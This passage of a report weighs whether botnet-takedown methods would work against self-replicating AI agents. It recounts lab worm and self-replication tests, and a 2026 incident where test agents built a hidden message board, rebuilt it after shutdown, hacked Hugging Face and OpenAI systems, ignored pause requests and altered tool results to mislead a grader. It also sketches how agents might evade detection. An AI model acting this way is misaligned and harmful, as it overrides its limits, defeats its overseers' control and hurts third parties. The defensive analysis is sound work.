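Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm took over these machines in 41 of 67 attempts (61 percent) by reading published information about the flaws while it was running. This shows that a worm can start using a new flaw without its author's help. But instructions for exploiting the flaws were already public, so the result is not evidence that the model could find such flaws itself.

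#### What the test left out

The network was easier to attack than a real one because every machine had a flaw and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues wrote that the results do not show whether the worm could find rare targets on a well-protected network or survive there once defenders were looking for it. They also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

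The researchers also gave the model ready-made tools for copying the worm, because it kept making errors at this step. The model dealt with whatever went wrong. In the main seven-day runs, the worm did not depend on stolen computing power and could not run out of it, because a shared pool of the researchers' GPUs ran the model for every copy. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, the worm set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

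The paper was still under peer review when it appeared, and the researchers withheld some of their methods for safety. Outsiders will find it hard to check the results until the university starts giving vetted researchers access to the worm. Because the worm could change its own code, the researchers did not rely on its logs. They inspected the machines separately to confirm each infection, which makes the counts more believable.

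### Palisade's replication test

A month earlier, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had tested whether models could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, counted an attempt as successful if the new copy answered requests. The first four models below are open-weight models from the Qwen family and copied their own weights:

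| Model | Runs | Refused | Working copies | Success, all runs | Success, excluding refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 73% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |

Claude and GPT run on their companies' servers and have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them copy Qwen's weights instead. Claude's 81 percent therefore measures how well it could break in and install a model, not whether it could copy itself. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had a rate of 6 percent.

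Several models often refused to attack a server when told to. This would do little to stop someone who wanted to release a worm, because Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent, and users can remove the safety training of an open-weight model.

In one demonstration, copies of an AI model made further copies of themselves. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy, which attacked the third machine, and so on. The third copy was running after 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the test. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success and only one try, a three-step chain would succeed about 4 percent of the time. The test shows that such a chain is possible, but most attempts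 would probably fail.

#### How realistic was it?

Each target had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. The instructions also named the target, so the models never had to search the internet for one. Few internet servers have a suitable GPU, and Air and colleagues thought that finding a vulnerable one would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

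Outside experts raised some of the same points in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described the system as "a worm with a planner attached", and Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence compared it to ordinary automated hacking. They also thought copying a model would be easy to notice. The Morris worm got in with a 99-line program, but the largest Qwen model tested is about 119 gigabytes, which takes about 16 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection at full speed.

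Air and colleagues had already argued that transfers this large are routine where people work with AI models. Both sides may be right, since a 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out in an ordinary office but attract less attention in a data centre full of GPUs. The office, however, probably has no machine that could run the model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together to break into a real company, Hugging Face, without being told to. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI had turned off many of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, but the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

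Two groups have published detailed accounts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI published its own summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day, along with a longer technical report.

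#### A message board that came back

The agents communicated through a server that OpenAI ran to supply them with software packages. In May one agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The agents also found ways to reach the internet through the server.

By 4 July the agents were using the server so heavily that it stopped working. Staff took it offline the next day, fixed several security problems and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, staff did not know the board existed, and the agents had found another way to communicate within two days. OpenAI gives slightly different dates. It says testing resumed on 7 July and a new board appeared on 8 July, three days after the shutdown.

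The agents that built the second board were in new test runs, so this was not one group of agents surviving a shutdown. However, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* noted that the main model had been in training while the first board existed. The model may have learned the habit then, in which case erasing the board would not have removed the habit.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, for example, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

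#### What the agents did

About 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that users had accidentally made public. The next day the agents ran their own commands on the company's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 server processes and downloaded four private code collections. One agent left commands in a public dataset, where the hacked servers collected them. Glassworm's operators had used Google Calendar in a similar way.

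The agents also organised themselves to some extent. Some searched for passwords, others looked for flaws, and a few assigned work to the rest. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. Agents with little chance of finishing their own tasks sometimes ran experiments that could ruin their runs but might help the others. Agents also interfered with one another, ignored requests to pause and caused crashes.

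#### Why they did it

Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the test's published description and believed the grading program would also check how they had got the flag, so they wanted to find a way around this check.

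Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking program worked, and secondarily to find answers. OpenAI put more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The board's messages support Wijk and colleagues' conclusion, since many agents already had their flags. The attack was pointless either way, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check.

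In their recorded reasoning, agents often noted that the attack was outside their task and possibly unauthorised, but they went ahead. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it had been finding out, fairly cautiously, what it could do. The agents did harm Hugging Face, which had to investigate and replace its passwords as it would after an attack by criminals, but the evidence does not suggest that they wanted to harm the company or to escape.

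#### How it ended

The attack slowed on its own when many agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators, ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues did not know why so many had stopped at once. Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July. It reported the break-in on 16 July and attributed it to AI agents but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack to its tests only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its systems.

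By then the agents had also broken into OpenAI's research systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found a stored signing key and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Similarly, whoever finds the controls of an abandoned botnet can use them again.

In the early hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts. By 23 July they reported that every job using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. OpenAI also moved the models' weights to restricted storage.

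Shutting the agents down took days even though OpenAI owned the computers that ran the models. The agents had taken over other companies' machines and used them to store files, run commands and reach other systems, but the published accounts do not describe an agent moving its model to an outside computer. Stopping the jobs at OpenAI therefore stopped the agents, but the same step would not have stopped the chain of copies in Palisade's test.

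#### How reliable are the accounts?

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access, with about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. But the records were so long that the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to read them, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential information, although the investigators stated that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions was missing.

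Agents had altered tool results in at least 96 of the records, apparently to test whether they could mislead the marking program. The investigators found only small alterations but could not rule out larger ones that were harder to spot. The records contained no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

The investigators also wrote that they did not want to discourage other AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had influenced some of their decisions about the text. The basic facts are still well supported, because Hugging Face separately reconstructed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and had found the break-in before OpenAI admitted its part.

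### Other incidents

Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by Anthropic, also escaped from the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to Anthropic's 2026 account, which Air and colleagues cite, the model found and exploited real security flaws by itself to get out. It did not copy its weights or replicate during the incident.

Accidents have also happened outside security tests. In December 2025, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. This is a small example of an AI system taking computing resources it had not been given.

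Axios described how a man in Australia asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that was full, and then to move him up the waiting list. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's place. It went further than he had asked, but it was still carrying out his request, so it was not out of control in the way a rogue AI would be.

### What nobody has seen yet

The botnets kept running on other people's computers for years while people tried to remove them, but as of autumn 2026 there was no public report of an AI system doing the same.

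In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying a model's weights out of where they are kept, setting up a copy on another machine, and staying there for long periods. They judged that the models of the time were not a credible threat, though the models had many of the component skills and were improving quickly. The 2026 tests combined several of these abilities. Copying out the weights is hardly an obstacle for an open-weight model, since anyone can download them. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face although nobody had suggested it.

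There is less evidence for the ability to stay on a machine than for the other abilities. The Toronto worm ran for seven days, but nobody was trying to remove it, and Palisade's chain ended after less than three hours. The closest real case is the return of the message board at OpenAI, but the staff had erased it by accident and were not looking for the agents.

There is also little evidence that models would try to spread without encouragement. Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Some experiments have produced such attempts by giving models a reason to spread. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had the means and were under pressure to keep a service running. The Hugging Face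 attack fits this pattern, since the agents broke rules to finish a task and might also have tried to copy themselves if that had helped.

The lack of public reports is only moderate evidence that no such system exists. Most security tools missed SocksEscort's servers for years, and they might also miss a quiet AI system. But a large model needs expensive GPUs, and the people paying for them would probably notice someone else using them. The lack of reports is therefore stronger evidence against systems that use the largest models than against those that use small ones like Qwen3.6-27B, which may soon run on a powerful home computer.

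People may also release such systems on purpose. In August 2026, Michael Dalton of OpenAI told a security conference to expect attackers to use groups of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. One of the outside investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

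## Which steps would work against goal-directed agents

Most methods defenders used against botnets relied on the malware doing only what its author had scripted. A goal-directed agent chooses its own steps and tries others when they fail, so some of those methods would stop working. Nobody has had to remove such an agent from other people's computers, and the evidence is stronger for some steps of a shutdown than for others. Some answers are shown (an experiment or a real incident supports them), some are argued (researchers have given reasons but no test), and some are guessed (they only extrapolate from the history of malware).

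An agent that runs its own copy of a model, such as an open-weight model on its own hardware, is the hardest to stop because it has no account that a company can close. An agent that uses a company's model over the internet is easier to stop, since the company can cut off its access. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign, probably by Chinese state hackers, in which AI agents did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts within about ten days.

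### Noticing the agent

Antivirus companies caught most polymorphic viruses because the mutation engine and the decrypted body stayed the same in every copy. An agent's attacks need not share a constant part. The Toronto worm worked out a separate attack for each machine, so a signature taken from one attack would have been of little use against the next.

The agent still needs its model, though, and the model is an enormous file. WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread around the world in 2017, had a main program of about 3.6 megabytes. The table compares it with three open-weight models, including the largest Qwen model that Air and colleagues tested. The last column assumes a home or small office connection that uploads 20 megabits per second:

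| File | Size | Compared with WannaCry | Time to upload |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WannaCry's main program | 3.6 MB | 1 | 1.4 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, compressed | 19.9 GB | 5,500 times | 2.2 hours |
| Largest Qwen model in the replication test | 119 GB | 33,000 times | 13 hours |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, uncompressed | 964 GB | 270,000 times | 4.5 days |

A defender who finds one of these files knows which model is on the machine but not who is using it, because many people run open models for ordinary work. The file would look suspicious on an accountant's computer but not in a university's GPU cluster, where an agent could also run only during busy hours.

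An agent could also disguise the file by changing one of its billions of numbers, which would defeat a scanner that looks for an exact match. A scanner that compared a sample of the numbers would still recognise the model, much as emulators found the constant body of a polymorphic virus. It is unclear how long that would work, because the agent could retrain the model or switch to another one.

The agent could also keep the model only on a few computers with GPUs and put small programs on the other machines to collect information and carry out instructions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked roughly this way, since their model stayed on OpenAI's computers. These programs could be as hard to find as ordinary bots, but they would need a connection to the model, and defenders could cut that connection.

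Decoys may work better against agents than against scripted malware. When researchers planted fake machines and files in test networks, AI attackers spent about 90 percent of their commands on these decoys. A more capable agent might learn to avoid them, as Emotet's operators learned to recognise security researchers.

### Cutting it off

Computers infected with Conficker kept infecting others after defenders blocked the worm's domain names, but most of the infected computers could not get a better version of the worm. An agent might not need orders or updates. The Toronto worm ran for a week without either, although nobody was trying to stop it. Isolating an agent is less useful than isolating a bot because the agent can keep working on its goal and may improve its methods.

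Agents that divide up work still have to communicate. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board within days of losing the old one, which is some evidence that agents can replace a lost channel. But nobody was blocking them, and replacing channels would be harder if defenders kept closing each new one.

An agent could also correct the flaws that let defenders into peer-to-peer botnets. Sality's bots accepted any machine that followed their protocol, and the operator never replaced that protocol. An agent could write a new one that required each peer to prove its identity with a secret key, though this has been argued but not shown. In the simplest version, all the copies share one key, so defenders who capture a single machine can read the key and pose as a copy. Giving each copy its own key would limit the damage, but the copies would then have to agree on which keys to distrust.

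Defenders can also send false messages to copies of an agent, which might persuade the language model to stop working or reveal where other copies are. False entries in the peer lists of Sality's bots changed only which machines the bots contacted. Researchers have taken over test agents by planting instructions in text the agents read. But finding a reliable trick usually takes hundreds or thousands of attempts with feedback from the target, and a defender may get only a few exchanges before the agent moves on. If the agent runs on a published model, defenders can practise on their own copy.

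#### Shutting down what it runs on

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) called firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They warned that containment could fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. The laboratory tests of agents left out most of these safeguards, so nobody knows how well they would have worked.

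*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes responding in two stages, containment and then neutralisation. Containment cuts off what the system needs to operate. A system active around the world would need data centres, networks and electricity, and eventually factories and robots to maintain them. Neutralisation removes the system before anyone restores the infrastructure, because dormant copies on other devices could start up again. The Sality operation achieved only containment, since the virus remained on the machines after the defenders isolated them. That was tolerable because an isolated Sality bot could not reconnect to the botnet on its own.

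The proposed measures become more drastic as incidents become more severe, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and finally cutting power. Gruetzemacher accepts that cutting power would cause catastrophic harm, for example to people on life support. Fear of that harm might make officials wait too long, so he also recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power in advance.

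Another RAND analysis from 2025, by Vermeer, examined global options such as shutting down the internet, using AI tools against the rogue system, and damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. An internet shutdown would need the consent of many organisations, as blocking Conficker's domain names did, but it would also require network operators to disconnect their own customers.

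Containment on a smaller scale has worked once, when OpenAI staff stopped the company's agents by shutting down the jobs running their model, although it took several days to find all of them. The method should also work against an agent that keeps its model on a few rented servers, as long as defenders can find the servers and reach them at about the same time, as police did with the Emotet botnet. An agent that had prepared copies elsewhere would survive.

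### Cleaning machines and closing the holes

An agent would have little reason to keep a removal command like the ones police used against Retadup and PlugX. The agent's developers could build in an off switch, but an attacker might steal it, and an agent that can edit its own code might disable it. So far, these claims rest on argument alone.

Deleting the agent from a machine defenders have found should be easy, because a 20-gigabyte file is hard to overlook. Doing it fast enough is harder. In the equation for orphaned infections, malware dies out only if defenders remove copies faster than each copy can make new ones. The Toronto worm infected a machine about every eight hours, even early on when there were only a few copies, so a single copy could make up to three more a day. To wipe it out, defenders would have had to remove copies within about eight hours on average.

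Real networks would be much less favourable to the worm than the test network. If finding a suitable machine took a hundred times as long, each copy would have to survive for about a month just to keep the number of copies steady. The real search time is unknown, and it could determine whether a self-spreading agent lasts.

Removing only some copies would slow the worm but not stop it, because the remaining copies would keep retrying, as they did in the tests by Guan and colleagues. The same is true of ordinary worms, but an agent can also change its approach between attempts.

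#### Would patching be enough?

Fixing flaws protected computers against Code Red and the Morris worm, and it would protect them against an agent that used the same flaws. The Toronto worm could also use flaws that became public after its model was trained. Patching still works against those flaws, but it has to be faster. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, while attackers began using newly disclosed flaws after five days on average.

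In *AI Replication*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) expected the old defences to hold. He argued that large worms had become rarer since the 2000s because spies and criminals came to value powerful software flaws too highly to waste them on a noisy worm, operating systems became harder to exploit, patches arrived sooner, and defenders got better at detecting and sinkholing outbreaks. He also argued that an agent usually can't examine a remote system closely enough to find new flaws in it, and that AI would help defenders far more than attackers.

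Part of this argument is now out of date. In 2024 Rohlf thought replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term because no model could break into systems well enough to replicate. Since then, agents have broken into Hugging Face and, in tests, copied models between deliberately vulnerable servers. But his point about remote systems may still hold, because the agents in the replication tests attacked known or simple flaws, and those that broke into Hugging Face started with login details that users had accidentally published.

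Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied criminals and states using AI to write destructive worms, not agents acting on their own. The main obstacle they identified was "elite exploits", which are attacks that need no action by the victim, give the attacker extensive control, and work against widely used software. The US National Security Agency had developed the exploits behind WannaCry and NotPetya, another destructive worm. A group called the Shadow Brokers published them in April 2017, and both worms appeared within two months. Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya.

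Halstead and Righetti surveyed 17 to 21 security experts and forecasters in each round, mostly during 2025. One scenario supposed that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers build an elite exploit in three months. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026 was roughly three times as high in this scenario as in one where AI did not improve. The sample was small, and the estimates are only a rough guide. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this ability in 2031. Halstead and Righetti now expect it sooner, because models have become much better at writing exploits.

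A rogue agent may not need an elite exploit. Mirai infected hundreds of thousands of devices by trying a list of default passwords. Elite exploits matter most for a worm that has to reach millions of computers before anyone can react. An agent that wanted only to keep running could spread slowly through weak passwords and old flaws, and tighter control of elite exploits would not stop it.

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, automated systems found 86 percent and patched 68 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code. The average cost was $152 per task. This is the best evidence that AI will help defenders, but a patch protects only the machines where it is installed. Hospitals cannot always stop their equipment for an update, and many cameras and routers no longer receive updates.

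### No one to arrest

Levashov's arrest probably kept Kelihos from returning, and unpaid wages helped break up TrickBot. But an agent needs no wages and cannot be jailed. Rohlf conceded this even though he doubted that agents would replicate soon: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers."

An agent could also do much of the operator's work itself, including testing disguises, replacing servers and answering messages. There is evidence for only some of this. In the RepliBench tests of 2025, agents could rent computers through cloud providers' interfaces but failed identity checks. An agent that gets past such checks by hiring people or using stolen identities has helpers whom police can find and arrest.

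*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that nobody would have the legal authority to shut down a population of agents once it was spreading on its own, even though their actions could still be traced to the organisation that first deployed them. Air and colleagues likewise warn that such a population would have "no single off switch". Both claims are probably right, but defenders have faced similar problems before. The Morris worm had no off switch either, and defenders dealt with it by closing the flaws it exploited. No authority could order the world's domain registries to block Conficker, so defenders formed a coalition. However, they have never had to use these methods against software that responds to what they do.

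#### Paying for GPUs

An agent depends less on people than a botnet does but more on expensive hardware. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, one data-centre GPU costs about $17,500 a year. Sality's known thefts came to at least $19,000 a year, enough to rent roughly one GPU. Emotet's operators spent almost $500,000 on infrastructure in two years, enough to rent about 14 GPUs for that period.

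The Toronto worm's model could run on one GPU, but estimates for an agent that could sustain months of sophisticated attacks range from tens of GPUs to hundreds. A hundred GPUs would cost about $1.75 million a year. An agent could earn that through extortion, as Conti did, but that would attract the police. It could also use stolen passwords to get computing power for free, but the owners may notice the extra use and cancel the passwords, so the agent would have to keep finding more.

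METR argued in 2024 that authorities would find it hard to shut down rogue agents running on hidden clusters of computers. Many GPUs are untracked, and some companies rent them out with few checks. An agent could pay people to buy chips through front companies and spread them over dozens or hundreds of sites with no visible link between them. Police would have to find each site separately, and the remaining sites could replace any that were shut down. Hacker groups organised in separate cells have also been difficult to eliminate completely.

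Sceptics reply that an agent becomes easier to find as it grows. It has to pay for more hardware, use more electricity and trust more people, any of whom might steal the chips or call the police. Governments may also find it easier to restrict sales of computing power than to prevent the crimes that fund it. These arguments are much stronger against a large rogue population than a small one. The two sides may therefore disagree less than they appear to, because a network could be too small to threaten governments and still too scattered to eliminate, as is already the case with cybercrime.

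That balance could change if a government protected the agent. Russia has left many ransomware operators alone, and militias in Myanmar protect scam centres for money. An agent would have more trouble getting such protection, since officials might not trust it or might seize its computers. The balance could also change if models learned to improve themselves with little hardware. Both possibilities are speculative.

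### Published weights and published malware

The closest precedent for a rogue agent running on an open-weight model is Mirai after its author released the source code. Convicting Mirai's authors did little to stop the other people using it, and arresting the developers of an open-weight model would do as little to stop an agent that already had the weights.

Mirai's code could run on a cheap camera, while a capable model needs a GPU with a lot of memory. This limits where an agent can run, but less so over time, because models that run on a single gaming GPU have tended to match the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Restricting hardware therefore only delays the spread of agents with a given level of ability.

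Published weights also have many legitimate uses, unlike Mirai's code. Internet providers could block Mirai's traffic without harming anyone, but a company that deleted every copy of a popular model from its servers would disrupt thousands of customers. Defenders would so have to identify the particular agent using the model, which is harder than recognising the model.

Inherited mistakes would help defenders against both botnets and agents. Many Mirai variants kept the original scanning pattern, and agents built on the same published model would share its weaknesses, so a message that fooled one might fool others. Mirai's operators could have removed that pattern by editing a line or two of code, but changing how a model responds usually requires further training. An agent could switch to another model, but it might then pursue its goal less competently or pursue a different goal.

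#### Knowing that it has gone

Conficker's bots kept contacting sinkholes for years because they were programmed to. A hidden agent might contact nobody, so, as with Emotet in 2021, its silence would not prove that it was gone.

An agent based on a published model might leave very little to find, because it would not have to hide the model. A small program containing its instructions, notes and passwords could wait on an ordinary computer and download the weights again later. Defenders could look for such programs but would be about as likely to miss them as any other malware. The agent would be most vulnerable when it returned, because it would have to find a GPU and make a large download while people were watching for it.

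It is also uncertain whether the returning copy would still have the same goal. If agents rewrite their own instructions, small errors may accumulate, and copies that have been apart for months may disagree about what to do. They could then interfere with one another, as some of the agents at OpenAI did. This could weaken the group, but it could also leave defenders facing several agents with different goals.

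The table sets the main steps against the evidence for agents that run their own models:

| Step | What defenders relied on | Would it work against an agent? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the code | Every copy shared an engine or a body | Poorly for its attacks, better for its model file | Shown for attacks, guessed for the file |
| Noticing unusual activity | Overloaded machines or heavy traffic | Often better, because of GPU use and large files | Argued |
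| Blocking orders | Bots looked for orders in fixed places | Poorly, since it needs no orders | Shown in a laboratory |
| Poisoning peer lists | Bots trusted any peer and kept the same protocol | Less well, though false messages might deceive it | Argued |
| Seizing servers | The network depended on a few machines | Yes, if its model runs on machines that defenders can find | Shown once, on OpenAI's own computers |
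| Sending a removal command | The malware obeyed whoever held its server | Probably not | Argued |
| Patching | Each worm used a few known flaws | Yes, but defenders would have less time | Shown in a laboratory |
| Arresting operators | People did the maintenance | Only against human helpers | Argued |
| Cutting off money and hardware | Rarely decisive, since bots cost little | Better, since it needs GPUs | Argued |
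| Watching for a return | Infected machines contacted sinkholes | Poorly, if dormant copies stay silent | Guessed |
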